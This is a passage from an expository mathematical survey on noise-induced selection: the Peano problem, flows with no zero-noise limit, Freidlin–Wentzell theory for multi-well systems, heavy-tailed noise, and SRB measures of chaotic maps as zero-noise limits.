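Noise can also consist of jumps. In a stable Lévy process with index α between 1 and 2, upward jumps larger than z occur at a rate C₊z^(−α) and downward jumps at a rate C₋z^(−α), so small jumps are much more common than large ones. Pavlyukevich and Pilipenko (2020), in *Generalized Peano problem with Lévy noise*, prove that this noise also eliminates the waiting solutions and leaves the two extreme paths. The selection happens so quickly and so close to 0 that only the small jumps affect it. The weights of the two paths depend on the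 index α, the ratio C₊/C₋, the exponent γ and the ratio A₊/A₋, but nobody had a formula for them in 2020. If the drift and noise are both symmetric, each weight must be 1/2, but asymmetric jumps remove the symmetry even when the drift is symmetric.

For these power-law drifts, the two extreme paths are the same for every noise in a class that includes Brownian and stable Lévy noise, but the probability of each path depends on the noise. We can therefore predict that the particle leaves at once without knowing the noise in detail, but we need that knowledge to predict where it goes.

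### A flow with no zero-noise limit

In higher dimensions, the scale function method no longer gives an explicit answer, and most positive results assume a simple kind of singularity. *On a selection problem for small noise perturbation in multidimensional case* (Pilipenko and Proske, 2015) allows the drift to jump across a plane. If the drift points away from the plane on both sides, a particle that starts on the plane leaves to either side with a probability proportional to the speed at which the drift moves it away on that side. This is the one-dimensional formula with γ = 0. If the drift points towards the plane on both sides, the particle slides along the plane, and the limit is a single path.

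Galeati and colleagues show that no such result can hold for all continuous velocity fields. They consider particles in a square with opposite edges joined, carried by a fluid of constant density between times 0 and 1. The velocity is Hölder continuous, meaning that velocities at two points a distance r apart differ by at most a constant times r^α. The exponent α can be arbitrarily close to 1 but not equal to 1, which would make the velocity Lipschitz. The noise can be Brownian motion, a stable Lévy process of any index up to 2, or fractional Brownian motion, whose successive movements are correlated. The velocity only has to be smooth enough for the noisy equation to have a unique solution.

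Their theorem provides a velocity field and a sequence of noise levels ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, … that shrink to zero. For all starting points outside an arbitrarily small fraction of the square, the particle's final positions at even-numbered and odd-numbered levels stay at least a fixed distance apart. Noise therefore doesn't select a path, or even a probability distribution over paths, because the distributions at even and odd levels also stay apart. In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, only a particle that starts exactly at 0 has more than one path.

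The construction mixes the fluid and then unmixes it. Colour the square like a chessboard with squares of side a₀, and choose a sequence of much smaller sides a₁, a₂, a₃, … Stage q of the mixing turns a chessboard of side a_(q−1) into one of side a_q in two steps:

1. Horizontal strips of height a_q slide half an old square to the left or to the right, in alternation, so that neighbouring strips end up with opposite colours.
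2. Every other vertical strip of width a_q slides up by a_q.

Infinitely many stages fit into the time before t = 1/2, and at t = 1/2 the colours are perfectly mixed. The fluid then repeats the movements in reverse, from the finest stage to the coarsest. Just before stage q is reversed, the whole fluid also shifts sideways by a_q, the width of one small square, so that black and white swap places.

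The noise level ε_q is √(a_q a_(q+1)), which is much smaller than a_q but much larger than a_(q+1). During the first q stages, the noise is too weak to move a particle out of its strip unless the particle is very close to an edge. During the later stages, the strips are so narrow that the particle wanders across many of them, and their opposite velocities nearly cancel. The remaining displacement, including the later sideways shifts, is small compared with a_q. The particle therefore moves almost as if only the first q stages, their reversals and q colour exchanges had taken place. A particle that starts in a black square ends in a black square if q is even and in a white one if q is odd. Each reduction of the noise to the next level adds one more exchange, so the final colour keeps alternating as the noise tends to zero.

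At these noise levels, a particle's final position is barely random, since its variance tends to zero. We can predict the destination if we know the noise level, but it depends on that level however small the noise is. The same argument shows that smoothing does not solve the problem in general. Leaving out all stages after the q-th gives a smooth velocity field with a single path from each point. As q increases, these fields converge to the original one, but their paths keep alternating between the two colours.

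The sides shrink according to a_(q+1) ≈ a_q^(1+δ) for a small δ, which makes the velocity almost Lipschitz. During stage q + 1, velocities of order a_q change over distances not much greater than a_(q+1). The change in velocity divided by the α-th power of the distance is roughly a_q^(1−α(1+δ)). This ratio stays bounded if α is slightly below 1, but not if α = 1.

Galeati and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to any velocity field in a suitable space can produce one with no zero-noise limit. Fields with a unique and stable path from every point are still typical in a topological sense (the set of such fields contains a countable intersection of dense open sets), and for these the limit exists. Both kinds therefore lie arbitrarily close to any given field. The velocity doesn't need to depend on time: in three dimensions, they let the third coordinate play the role of time and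 obtain a steady flow without a limit.

### Spontaneous stochasticity and lost variance

The Peano example with vanishing Brownian noise is a simple case of spontaneous stochasticity, in which the outcome stays random even as the noise put into the system vanishes. Ruffenach contrasts this with chaos. In a chaotic system, an initial error δ grows roughly like δe^(λt), so it becomes large after a time of about log(1/δ)/λ. Reducing the error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles this time, and a perfectly known starting point would determine the whole future. In the Peano example, a particle that starts at δ > 0 is at (√δ + t/2)² at time t. This tends to t²/4 as δ → 0, so measuring a starting point near 0 more precisely doesn't postpone the particle's separation from one that starts at −δ.

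Ruffenach also distinguishes strong from weak spontaneous stochasticity. In the strong form, the outcomes converge to one probability distribution that is not concentrated on a single outcome. In the weak form, different sequences of perturbations lead to different distributions. Random starting conditions produced a stable distribution in Ruffenach's wave equation, which is evidence of the strong form.

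For a substance carried by a fluid, such as dye, spontaneous stochasticity has a measurable counterpart. Let ρ be the concentration of dye in a fluid of constant density with velocity u. With molecular diffusion,

ρ_t + u·∇ρ = (ε²/2)Δρ.

Diffusion evens out the dye, which reduces the integral of ρ² by ε²∫∫|∇ρ|² dx dt. The flow has anomalous dissipation if this loss doesn't vanish as ε → 0. The energy loss at a shock doesn't vanish in this limit either.

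The loss is tied to the randomness of particle paths. To find the concentration at a point x, trace a noisy particle back from x to time 0 and average the initial concentration ρ₀ over its possible origins. If Y is the random origin, ρ(t, x) is the expected value of ρ₀(Y). The flow preserves area, so the integral of ρ₀² equals the integral over x of the expected value of ρ₀(Y)². Subtracting the integral of ρ(t, x)² gives

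loss = ∫ Var(ρ₀(Y)) dx.

Suppose half of a unit square starts with concentration ρ = 1 and the other half with ρ = 0. If every particle is equally likely to have come from either half, the final concentration is 1/2 everywhere. The integral of ρ² falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and for each endpoint, the initial concentration at the particle's random origin has variance 1/4. Anomalous dissipation can therefore occur for some initial dye exactly when the backward paths stay random in the limit for a set of endpoints with positive area.

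Galeati and colleagues credit Colombo, Crippa and Sorella with the first velocity field that has both anomalous dissipation and no unique limit for the dye. One sequence of diffusion strengths leads to a solution that conserves the integral of ρ², and another leads to a solution that loses some of it. In the chessboard flow, run backwards in time, both limits conserve the integral, because the paths become deterministic along each sequence. Selection can therefore fail without anomalous dissipation. L. Huysmans and E. Titi found limits in which the integral of ρ² falls and later rises. This is possible because only the dye's local averages converge. Very fine black and white stripes have the same local average as grey, and a flow that unmixes the stripes brings the contrast back.

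In Ruffenach's wave equation, mass is lost through many small collapses. A wave that focuses to a width L has a core mass roughly proportional to √L, so a single collapse has no effect in the limit. But in the simulations, the number of collapses grew without bound as the perturbation shrank. Together, the collapses account for the finite loss of mass when the perturbation is viscosity, and their interactions explain why neither perturbation selects a single wave. Light beams may offer an experimental test, since experiments have already shown that a collapsing beam loses its phase, which affects how it later interacts with other beams.

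### Velocity fields regular enough for selection

Selection is possible in any dimension if the velocity has derivatives in an averaged sense. In 1989 Ronald DiPerna and Pierre-Louis Lions studied fields whose derivatives are integrable and whose divergence is bounded. The derivatives may be infinite at some points, and exceptional starting points may have several paths. But there is only one way to assign a path to almost every starting point without compressing the fluid by more than a fixed factor. DiPerna and Lions noted that vanishing Brownian noise selects this flow, and later work extended this to essentially any additive noise. Luigi Ambrosio's theory covers fields that jump across surfaces, if their total variation is finite. According to Galeati and colleagues, these results also rule out anomalous dissipation and spontaneous stochasticity.

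The chessboard flow fails this test only at t = 1/2. In stage q + 1, the velocity jumps by about a_q across lines a distance a_(q+1) apart, so its total variation over the square is about a_q/a_(q+1). This ratio grows without bound as the mixing approaches t = 1/2. The Peano drift sgn(x)√|x| has an integrable derivative, but it fails because in one dimension the divergence is the derivative, which is infinite at 0.

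Some fields of constant density are singular only at the initial time: they satisfy Ambrosio's condition at every time after 0 but not up to time 0 itself. Galeati and colleagues report that, for these fields, solutions with Brownian noise still have a well-defined limit as the noise vanishes. In Nicolas De Pauw's example and similar ones, that limit is random for almost every starting point.

Drivas and Alexei Mailybaev smooth the velocity field instead of adding noise. They use a rescaled system and its attractors, the states it approaches over time, to find which solutions remain as the smoothing vanishes.

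## A particle in two wells: Freidlin–Wentzell theory

In the Peano example, the equation doesn't determine which path the particle takes. In a landscape with two valleys, the path is clear from every point except the top of the barrier, but the particle can come to rest in either valley. With any amount of noise, it eventually visits both, and the share of time it spends in each settles to a definite value in the long run. As the noise vanishes, the share for one valley usually approaches 100%, and which valley that is depends on the noise.

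### The landscape

Let U(x) be the height of the landscape at x, and let the particle obey

dX = −U′(X) dt + ε dW.

Without noise, the particle slides downhill at a speed equal to the slope. In the example below, the left well has its bottom at x = −3, the right well has its bottom at x = 1, and the barrier between them peaks at x = 0. The peak is 1 unit above the bottom of the left well and 2 units above the bottom of the right. Both wells are V-shaped, with slopes of 1/3 on the left and 2 on the right.

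As in the earlier two-state example, there are infinitely many stationary distributions at ε = 0 but only one for each ε > 0. Around 1970, Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a general method for finding where the unique distribution concentrates as ε goes to 0.

### The cost of a path

Suppose the particle moves at velocity v at a place where its velocity without noise would be b. Over a short time h, the noise must supply the difference, (v − b)h. The random push is normally distributed with variance ε²h, so its density at this value is proportional to exp(−(v − b)²h/(2ε²)). Pushes at different times are independent, so we can multiply these factors along a whole path φ(t). The result is exp(−S(φ)/ε²), where

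S(φ) = ½∫(φ′ − b(φ))² dt.

This is the action functional. It is zero if the path follows the noise-free equation and positive otherwise.

The large-deviation estimate extends this from single paths to events, such as reaching the top of the barrier within a time T. The probability of the event is roughly exp(−S_min/ε²), where S_min is the least action of any path that produces it. More exactly, ε² times the logarithm of the probability tends to −S_min as ε → 0. Only the path of least action matters in this limit because the others become negligible. A path with action 2.5 is about 150 times less likely than one with action 2 at ε² = 0.1, and e⁵⁰ times less likely at ε² = 0.01. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, credits Schilder with the estimate for pure Brownian motion in 1966, and Wentzell and Freidlin with the extension to equations with a drift.

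To leave the left well, the particle has to climb a distance of 3 against a velocity of −1/3. At a constant speed v this takes a time of 3/v and costs

½(v + 1/3)² · 3/v.

For a climb out of the left well at speed v, the action is about 2.67 when v = 1 and about 2.82 when v = 0.1. A fast climb needs strong pushes, and a slow one needs pushes against the slope for a long time. The smallest action is 2, at v = 1/3, the speed at which the particle would slide down without noise. In the right well, the smallest action is 4, at v = 2.

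Both costs are twice the height of the barrier, and Berglund's derivation shows why this holds for any landscape. Since b = −U′, the integrand contains

(φ′ + U′)² = (φ′ − U′)² + 4U′φ′.

The integral of U′φ′ over time is the height gained, so S is ½∫(φ′ − U′)² dt plus twice the height gained. The first term is zero when φ′ = U′, which is the downhill slide run backward in time.

### How long an exit takes

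The quasipotential V(x, y) is the lowest action of any path from x to y, however long the path takes. In the example, V(left, right) = 2 and V(right, left) = 4, since the descent from the top of the barrier adds no action.

The mean time to leave a well is roughly exp(V/ε²), where V is the minimum action needed to reach its edge from the bottom. We can divide time into blocks of fixed length. In each block, the particle has a chance of about exp(−V/ε²) of getting out. If it stays in the well, it soon slides back to the bottom and has the same chance in the next block, so the average number of blocks needed is about exp(V/ε²). The starting point within the well doesn't affect this estimate, because the particle reaches the bottom long before it escapes. Berglund reports a theorem by Day that the exit time, divided by its mean, has an exponential distribution in the limit, as we would expect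 from many independent trials with a small chance of success.

At ε² = 0.1, the estimates are e²⁰ for the left well and e⁴⁰ for the right one. If time is measured in seconds, a more exact calculation for this landscape gives mean crossing times of about 16 years from left to right and 1.3 billion years from right to left.

### Where the particle spends its time

On long time scales, the particle behaves like a system with two states, which it leaves at rates of about exp(−2/ε²) and exp(−4/ε²). In the stationary distribution, crossings in the two directions balance:

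p_left · exp(−2/ε²) ≈ p_right · exp(−4/ε²).

The particle is therefore about exp(2/ε²) times more likely to be in the right well than in the left. At ε² = 0.1, this factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. As ε goes to 0, the probability that the particle is in the right well tends to 1.

We can check the answer here because the stationary density is known exactly. It is proportional to exp(−2U(x)/ε²), so it concentrates where U is lowest. Integrating it over each well gives odds of e²⁰/6. The factor of 6 arises because the left well has gentler slopes, so the particle has more room near the bottom. It doesn't depend on ε, so it doesn't change the limit.

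### Forces without a landscape

In two or more dimensions, a force can have a circulating part, like the flow around a drain, and then no height function U describes it. Each path still has an action, which measures how unlikely it is under weak noise, so we can define the quasipotential V(x) as the lowest action of any path from a resting point to x. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, splits the velocity into −½∇V, which reduces V, and a circulating part perpendicular to ∇V, which leaves V unchanged. The least-action path out of the well reverses only the first part, so it generally differs from the path back down.

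In the Maier–Stein model, for example, a particle moves in a plane with two wells, and a parameter β adds circulation without moving the resting points or the pass between them. For β up to 3, the path of least action runs straight from one well to the other. For larger β, it curves on the way up to the pass, because leaving the well that way takes less action.

V satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation b·∇V + ½|∇V|² = 0, but this equation doesn't determine V. For the velocity b = −x, both V = 0 and V = x² are solutions that vanish at the resting point. Both are smooth, so the viscosity conditions can't exclude either. Defining V as the lowest cost selects V = x², because the lowest cost of reaching x from 0 in time T is x²/(1 − e^(−2T)), which falls to x² as T grows.

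Most quasipotentials have to be computed numerically. Simulating the particle until it escapes takes too long when the noise is weak, as the crossing times above show. Yan describes methods that compute V on a grid, which are practical in two or three dimensions, and methods that adjust a single path to minimize its Freidlin–Wentzell action, which also work in high dimensions. The minimizing path away from a resting point takes infinitely long, so the path-based methods parametrize it by arc length instead of time. *Stochastic Dynamics of the Two-Dimensional Low-to-High Transition System Driven by Multiplicative Noise* (2026) uses a neural network to find V for a model of a plasma that switches between two modes.

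The speed at which a system recovers from small disturbances can't replace this calculation. Yan simulates a plankton model with two stable states, A and B. After a small disturbance, the system returns to B almost twice as fast as to A, but it spends 64 percent of its time near A.

### Three or more wells

With more than two resting points, comparing exit costs is not enough, because it also matters where the particle goes after an exit. Consider three wells on a circle, with a steady wind that makes some crossings cheaper than the reverse. Suppose the direct crossings cost:

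| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | – | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | – |

No landscape has these costs, because in a landscape the cost of a loop is twice the total height climbed, which is the same in both directions. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A costs 1 + 5 + 4 = 10, while the opposite direction costs 5 + 6 + 3 = 14.

Freidlin and Wentzell's solution uses rooted trees. A tree with root A has one arrow leaving each of the other wells, and following the arrows always leads to A. Let W_A be the minimum total cost of the arrows in a tree with root A. The stationary probability of each well A is then roughly proportional to exp(−W_A/ε²).

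| Root | Trees and their costs | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| A | B→A and C→A: 7; B→C→A: 9; C→B→A: 9 | 7 |
| B | A→B and C→B: 7; C→A→B: 5; A→C→B: 11 | 5 |
| C | A→C and B→C: 10; A→B→C: 6; B→A→C: 8 | 6 |

B has the tree with the lowest total action, so the stationary distribution concentrates there. At ε² = 0.1, B is favoured by about e¹⁰, or 22,000, to 1 over C and by about e²⁰ to 1 over A. Yet C is the hardest well to leave, since leaving it takes an action of 4, compared with 3 for B. Most exits from B lead to A, and the particle soon returns because leaving A takes an action of only 1. Going from B to C takes an action of 5, which is more than the 4 needed to leave C. Yan computes a similar example, in which the well that is hardest to leave is also not selected because it is hard to reach.

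The method uses an exact theorem about systems that jump between finitely many states. The stationary probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all trees rooted at that state, where each tree contributes the product of the jump probabilities along its arrows. If each jump probability is roughly exp(−V/ε²), with V depending on the jump, then each product is roughly exp(−(sum of V)/ε²), and the tree with the smallest sum dominates when ε is small. The same argument applies to populations of players who make rare mistakes.

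### Changing the noise changes the winner

If the noise in the two-well system has a variance of ε²σ²(x) per unit of time, which depends on the position x, a push of a given size is more likely where σ² is large. The action of a path φ becomes ½∫(φ′ − b)²/σ² dt, and the climb with the least action adds 2|b|/σ² per unit of distance.

Let σ² = 4 throughout the right well's basin and 1 throughout the left's. The minimum action needed to leave the right well falls from 4 to 1, while that for the left well remains 2. At ε² = 0.1, the particle is now about e¹⁰ times as likely to be in the left well as in the right, although the potential and the motion without noise are unchanged. The favored well switches from right to left when σ² in the right basin rises above 2.

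The extra noise can have this effect even where the particle hardly ever goes. Suppose σ² = 4 only between x = 0 and x = 0.75, the upper three quarters of the slope out of the right well. Climbing the first quarter takes an action of 1 and the rest takes 3/4, for a total of 1.75, so the left well is still selected. At ε² = 0.1, a particle in the right well spends less than 0.01 percent of its time on the noisy stretch, but it has to cross this stretch to get out. The physicist Rolf Landauer called this the blowtorch effect. *Macroscopic Equation of Motion in Inhomogeneous media* describes his theorem that a change of temperature, even at very unlikely positions, can alter the relative stability of two states.

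Physics sometimes rules out such changes. If friction and noise both come from surroundings at a single temperature, the particle also slides four times as fast where the noise variance is four times as large. The ratio b/σ² is then unchanged, and the minimum action needed to leave the right well is still 4. Within this class of perturbations, the lowest point of the landscape is always selected, whatever the noise.

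Chemical reactions usually fall outside this class. *Large Deviations in Stochastic Dynamics* (Cirigliano, Piñeros and colleagues, 2026) examines the Schlögl model, in which the concentration of a substance has two stable values. The noise arises because molecules appear and disappear one at a time, so ε² corresponds to 1 divided by the volume. This noise favours the low concentration, whereas Brownian noise of constant variance would favour the high one. For the paper's parameters, the barrier to leaving the low state is about 0.0073 and the barrier to leaving the high state is about 0.0048, so at a volume of 10,000 the low state is favoured by about e²⁵ to 1. In a version with 40 compartments, the favoured state also depends on how fast molecules hop between compartments. This dependence disappears if we instead add Brownian noise to the deterministic equations.

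### Noise made of small jumps

Two kinds of noise with the same constant variance can select different wells, because the rate of escape from a well also depends on the shape of the noise distribution. Suppose the particle receives jumps of +hε² or −hε², equally likely, at a total rate of 1/(h²ε²). The variance per unit of time is then ε² for every h, as for Brownian noise. *Lévy noise drives an exponential acceleration in transition rates within metastable systems* (Yuan, 2025) identifies this scaling, with jump sizes proportional to the variance and a rate inversely proportional to it, as the one that preserves all the non-Gaussian features of the noise in the limit.

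To find the cost k per unit of distance climbed, suppose that the stationary density falls like exp(−kx/ε²) up the slope. Between one position and another a jump away, it differs by a factor of e^(hk). The jumps then balance the downhill drift if

(cosh(hk) − 1)/h² = k|U′|.

For very small h, the left side is k²/2 and we recover the Brownian value k = 2|U′|. For larger h, the left side grows faster with k, so the solution k is smaller. Yuan finds that general jump noise of this kind also lowers the effective barrier compared with Gaussian noise of equal variance.

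The reduction is greatest on steep slopes. In the example the right well is steep and the left one is gentle, so large enough jumps reverse the selection:

| Noise | Cost of leaving left | Cost of leaving right | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian, σ² = 1 | 2 | 4 | right |
| Brownian, σ² = 4 in the right basin | 2 | 1 | left |
| Brownian, σ² = 4 on the upper three quarters of the right slope | 2 | 1.75 | left |
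| Jumps of ±ε² | 1.93 | 2.47 | right |
| Jumps of ±2ε² | 1.78 | 1.68 | left |

### Noise with large jumps

In all these cases the particle climbs out through an unlikely series of small pushes. With stable Lévy noise it can escape faster, because a single jump can carry it over the barrier. For symmetric noise with index α and amplitude ε, jumps larger than z occur in each direction at rate (ε/z)^α. The particle must jump at least 3 to the right to leave the left well, and at least 1 to the left to leave the right well, so the mean exit times are about (3/ε)^α and (1/ε)^α. For α = 1 and ε = 0.01, these are 300 and 100. With Brownian noise of the same amplitude, the mean exit time from the left well would be about e^20000.

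Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2018), in *Metastable Behaviour of Small Noise Lévy-Driven Diffusions*, prove this for smooth landscapes that become steep enough far away. The height of the barrier has no effect on the exit times in the limit. If we speed up time by a factor of 1/ε^α, the motion converges to random jumps between the bottoms of the wells, at rates that depend only on the distances. For wells as wide as those in the example, the limiting process divides its time between the left and right wells in the ratio 3^α to 1. It spends 75 percent of its time in the left well for α = 1, and about 84 percent for α = 1.5.

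Brownian noise selects the deep, narrow well with certainty, while Lévy noise makes the shallow, wide one more likely but leaves the outcome random. When only the upward jumps have a heavy tail, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich find that the limiting process ends up in the rightmost well and stays there, regardless of the well's width or depth.

Large jumps have this effect only if they are common enough. In *The Kramers problem for SDEs driven by small, accelerated Lévy noise*, de Oliveira Gomes and Högele (2019) obtain Freidlin–Wentzell-type estimates for small, frequent jumps whose size distribution has exponentially light tails.

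Capping the jumps changes the selection again. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2026) studies a particle that moves in discrete steps scaled by a small number η, with heavy-tailed noise and a fixed limit on the distance moved in each step. Neural networks are often trained with such a cap on each update. If the particle needs at least J large jumps to leave a well, the exit takes on the order of (1/η)^(1 + J(α−1)) steps, where α > 1 describes the tail. With a cap of 2, the particle can leave the right well in one jump but needs two to leave the left. For α = 1.5 and η = 0.001, this gives about 32,000 steps for the right well and a million for the left. The ratio grows without bound as η shrinks, so the share of time spent in the narrow right well tends to zero. With a cap of 4, one jump is enough to leave either well, and both keep a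 positive share.

### Ties

If two wells have the same exit cost, the exponentials cancel and the factors in front of them decide. For a smooth landscape in one dimension, the mean time to cross from one well to another is close to

2π/√(κ|κ_top|) · exp(2H/ε²),

where H is the height of the barrier and κ and κ_top are the curvatures U″ at the bottom of the well and at the top of the barrier. This is the Eyring–Kramers law. Berglund notes that its version for several dimensions had no full proof until 2004.

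With two equally deep wells, H and κ_top are the same for both directions, so the share of time in each well is proportional to 1/√κ. Curvatures of 1 and 4 give shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The flatter well has the larger share because the particle has more room near its bottom. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives replaces κ, as *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) proves for any finite number of equally deep minima.

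If one of the wells is flatter still, all the probability concentrates there as ε → 0. Near a bottom shaped like y², the particle spreads over a distance of order ε, but near one shaped like y⁴, the distance is of order √ε, which is much larger. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, studies how fast stationary distributions converge in such cases.

The shares may also have no limit. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) shows that, on a bounded space without edges, stationary distributions always converge along some sequence of noise levels tending to zero, but different sequences may have different limits. The limits differ, for example, if the curvature of one of two equally deep wells keeps oscillating, ever more slowly in log |y|, as we approach the bottom.

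A tie is also sensitive to small changes in the landscape. If two wells have the same shape but one is deeper by cε², the odds in its favour are e^(2c) to 1 for every ε. Varying c can therefore produce any shares strictly between 0 and 1, even though the difference in depth vanishes as ε goes to 0. In that limit, a difference that shrinks more slowly than ε² puts all the probability in the deeper well, and one that shrinks faster has no effect.

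A near-tie can be just as misleading in a real system with a fixed amount of noise. Suppose two routes out of a well have actions of 2 and 2.2, and the second has a prefactor 100 times as large because its pass is much wider. At ε² = 0.1, the particle takes the higher-action route about 14 times as often. The lower-action route doesn't dominate until ε² is far below 0.04. Yan cites simulations of a fluid between two moving plates in which the observed transition to turbulence does not follow the least-action path.

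### Long times and small noise

All these results about long-run shares hold when time goes to infinity first and the noise goes to zero afterwards. If the noise goes to zero first, the particle never leaves the well it starts in, so the two limits can't be exchanged, as in the two-state example.

If time grows as the noise shrinks, the critical time scale is the mean exit time. Suppose the particle starts in the left well of the original example, with σ² = 1. At time exp(c/ε²), it is almost certainly still there if c < 2 and almost certainly in the right well if c > 2.

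With more wells, there can be several such changes. Suppose three wells lie in a row, and crossing from 1 to 2 takes a time of about exp(1/ε²), from 2 back to 1 about exp(3/ε²), from 2 to 3 about exp(5/ε²), and from 3 back to 2 about exp(6/ε²). A particle that starts in well 1 is in well 2 at times between exp(1/ε²) and exp(5/ε²), and in well 3 after that. At ε² = 0.1, the particle would stay in well 2 from about 20,000 to about e⁵⁰ units of time, even though well 3 is the final selection. *Metastability and time scales for parabolic equations with drift 2* (2024) derives the full sequence of critical time scales for a broad class of systems and describes the behaviour at each scale and between them.

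Simulated annealing, a method for finding the lowest point of a function, reduces the noise while the particle is moving. Bras describes it as a way to escape traps such as local minima. If ε² = c/log t, the particle's chance of leaving the left well per unit of time is about exp(−2/ε²) = t^(−2/c). If c > 2, the integral of this chance over all later times is infinite, so the particle eventually gets out, and its probability of being in the deeper right well tends to 1. If c < 2, the integral is finite, and the particle may stay in the left well forever.

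## Long-run averages of chaotic systems

A particle in a landscape with two wells needs noise to cross the barrier between them, so the type of noise often determines where it ends up. Chaotic systems amplify every small push by themselves, and their long-run averages are often the same for a wide class of noise. Rounding errors in a computer fall outside this class and can lead to a different average even when they are as small as random noise.

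### One map, many invariant measures

The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. For example, 0.3 goes to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, the map deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. The map is chaotic because the distance between two nearby numbers doubles at every step.

An invariant measure is a stationary distribution of a system without noise. The doubling map has infinitely many:

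- A point mass at 0 is invariant because 0 maps to itself.
- The numbers 1/3 and 2/3 map to each other, so probability 1/2 on each is invariant. Every other repeating cycle has a similar measure.
- The uniform measure is invariant because the points that land in an interval of length L come from two intervals of length L/2.
- Random binary digits, each equal to 1 with probability p independently of the others, also give an invariant measure, since deleting the first digit doesn't change the distribution of the rest. For p = 1/2 this is the uniform measure.

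Each of these measures describes the long-run averages of some orbits, but almost every starting point leads to the uniform measure. The binary digits of a number chosen uniformly at random behave like fair coin tosses.

### Kolmogorov's idea

Andrei Kolmogorov's idea was to add a little noise and keep only the invariant measures that remain as the noise vanishes. Cowieson and Young, in *SRB Measures as Zero-noise Limits*, argue that if the real world is always slightly noisy, these measures are idealizations of what we see. An invariant measure is stochastically stable over a class of noise if the stationary distributions converge to it for every noise in the class. (Evolutionary game theory uses the same phrase in a different sense.)

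For the doubling map, we can find the limit exactly. Suppose each step adds an independent random number ξ that has a density, such as one distributed uniformly between −ε and ε. For a stationary distribution, let c_k be the average of e^(2πikX), where k is a whole number. These averages determine the distribution, and for the uniform measure they are all zero except c₀. Replacing X by 2X + ξ leaves the distribution unchanged, so

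c_k = φ(k) c_(2k),

where φ(k) is the average of e^(2πikξ). Applying this n times gives

c_k = φ(k) φ(2k) φ(4k) ⋯ φ(2^(n−1)k) c_(2^n k).

Because ξ has a density, φ(m) tends to 0 as m grows. For k ≠ 0, the product therefore tends to 0 as n grows, and the last factor is at most 1 in size, so c_k = 0. This makes the uniform measure the only stationary distribution for every ε, and the limit is the same for all additive noise with a density.

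Vanishing noise does not select the point mass at 0, because the noise moves the state off 0 and the map then doubles its distance from 0 at every step. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the state is far from 0 after about 20 steps, and it spends about two steps in a million within ε of 0.

### Physical measures and SRB measures

An invariant measure is physical if it gives the long-run averages for a positive-volume set of starting points. A starting point picked at random then has a positive chance of producing these averages.

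Many chaotic systems contract in some directions while they expand in others. One example is a map that takes a point (x, y) in the unit square, doubles x as before, divides y by 3, and adds 2/3 to y if the old x was at least 1/2. Each step doubles widths and divides heights by 3, so it reduces areas to two thirds. After 50 steps, the map has squeezed the square into thin strips with a total area of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The limiting set has zero area, so no invariant measure has a density over the square. But one invariant measure is uniform in the x direction and concentrated on infinitely thin layers in the y direction.

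This is a Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measure, which has a density along the directions in which the system expands. Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen introduced these measures in the 1970s. In *What are SRB measures, and which dynamical systems have them?*, Young describes them as the invariant measures most compatible with volume when the system does not preserve volume.

An SRB measure is physical if it does not split into separate invariant parts and if small distances grow or shrink exponentially in every direction. Some physical measures are not SRB measures. For example, if all nearby states converge to a resting point, the point mass there is physical but not SRB, because no direction expands.

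### How expansion smooths the noise

Suppose each step in the square also adds a random push of up to ε in each direction. The effect of a push on x doubles with each step until it spreads evenly over the whole width. Its effect on y shrinks by a factor of three with each step, so all past pushes together change y by at most ε + ε/3 + ε/9 + ... = 3ε/2. As ε goes to 0, the effect on y vanishes, while the density in the x direction remains even.

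In general, expansion varies from place to place. On an attractor where the expansion is always strong enough, the total stretching along a short piece of an expanding curve varies only by a bounded factor, however many steps we take. A density along the curve therefore stays within fixed bounds. Young uses this argument to construct SRB measures.

Cowieson and Young use another test for SRB measures, which compares entropy with expansion. Lyapunov exponents are the average exponential rates at which a system stretches small distances in different directions, and the sum of the positive ones measures its total expansion. Entropy measures how much new information about the starting point each step reveals. Ruelle proved that entropy never exceeds total expansion. For smooth invertible maps, a measure is SRB if its entropy is positive and equals the total expansion.

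The same comparison works for the doubling map, even though the map isn't invertible. Its expansion is one bit per step for every invariant measure. The entropy is zero for a repeating cycle, about 0.47 bits for random digits with p = 0.9, and one bit only for the uniform measure.

François Ledrappier and Lai-Sang Young proved that entropy equals total expansion when the noise comes from random maps and the stationary distribution has a density. If both quantities change continuously as the noise vanishes, the equality also holds in the limit. Any limiting distribution with positive expansion is then an SRB measure.

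The strongest results concern Axiom A attractors, on which the map expands uniformly in some directions and contracts uniformly in the others. Yuri Kifer in 1974 and Young in 1986 proved that if such an attractor does not split into smaller ones, its unique SRB measure is stochastically stable. Cowieson and Young give a new proof for invertible maps with continuous second derivatives. They assume that at each step the noise replaces the map with an independently chosen random map that is close to it, including in its first and second derivatives, and that the next state's distribution has a density whatever the current state.

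Beyond this class, they also prove that for infinitely differentiable maps and similarly smooth noise, if total expansion does not drop below its limiting value as the noise vanishes, the limit consists only of SRB measures and measures without expansion. They also show that every attractor with one additional direction, in which the map may expand, contract or do neither, has an SRB measure, which they find by adding noise and letting it vanish. *Continuity properties of partial entropy* (2026) proves a counterpart without noise. Under some smoothness conditions and with a fixed number of expanding directions, if the SRB measures of a sequence of maps converge and their total expansion converges to that of the limit, then the limit is an SRB measure of the limiting map. Young notes that no general theorem guarantees the stochastic stability of SRB measures.

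### The figure-eight attractor

The condition on expansion can fail, for example in a flow in the plane with a resting point that attracts in one direction and repels in another. In this flow, the two paths that leave the point loop back to it and form a figure eight. If contraction at the point is stronger than expansion, nearby paths approach the eight and pass ever closer to the point. They stay longer on each visit, so the share of time they spend near the point tends to 100 percent.

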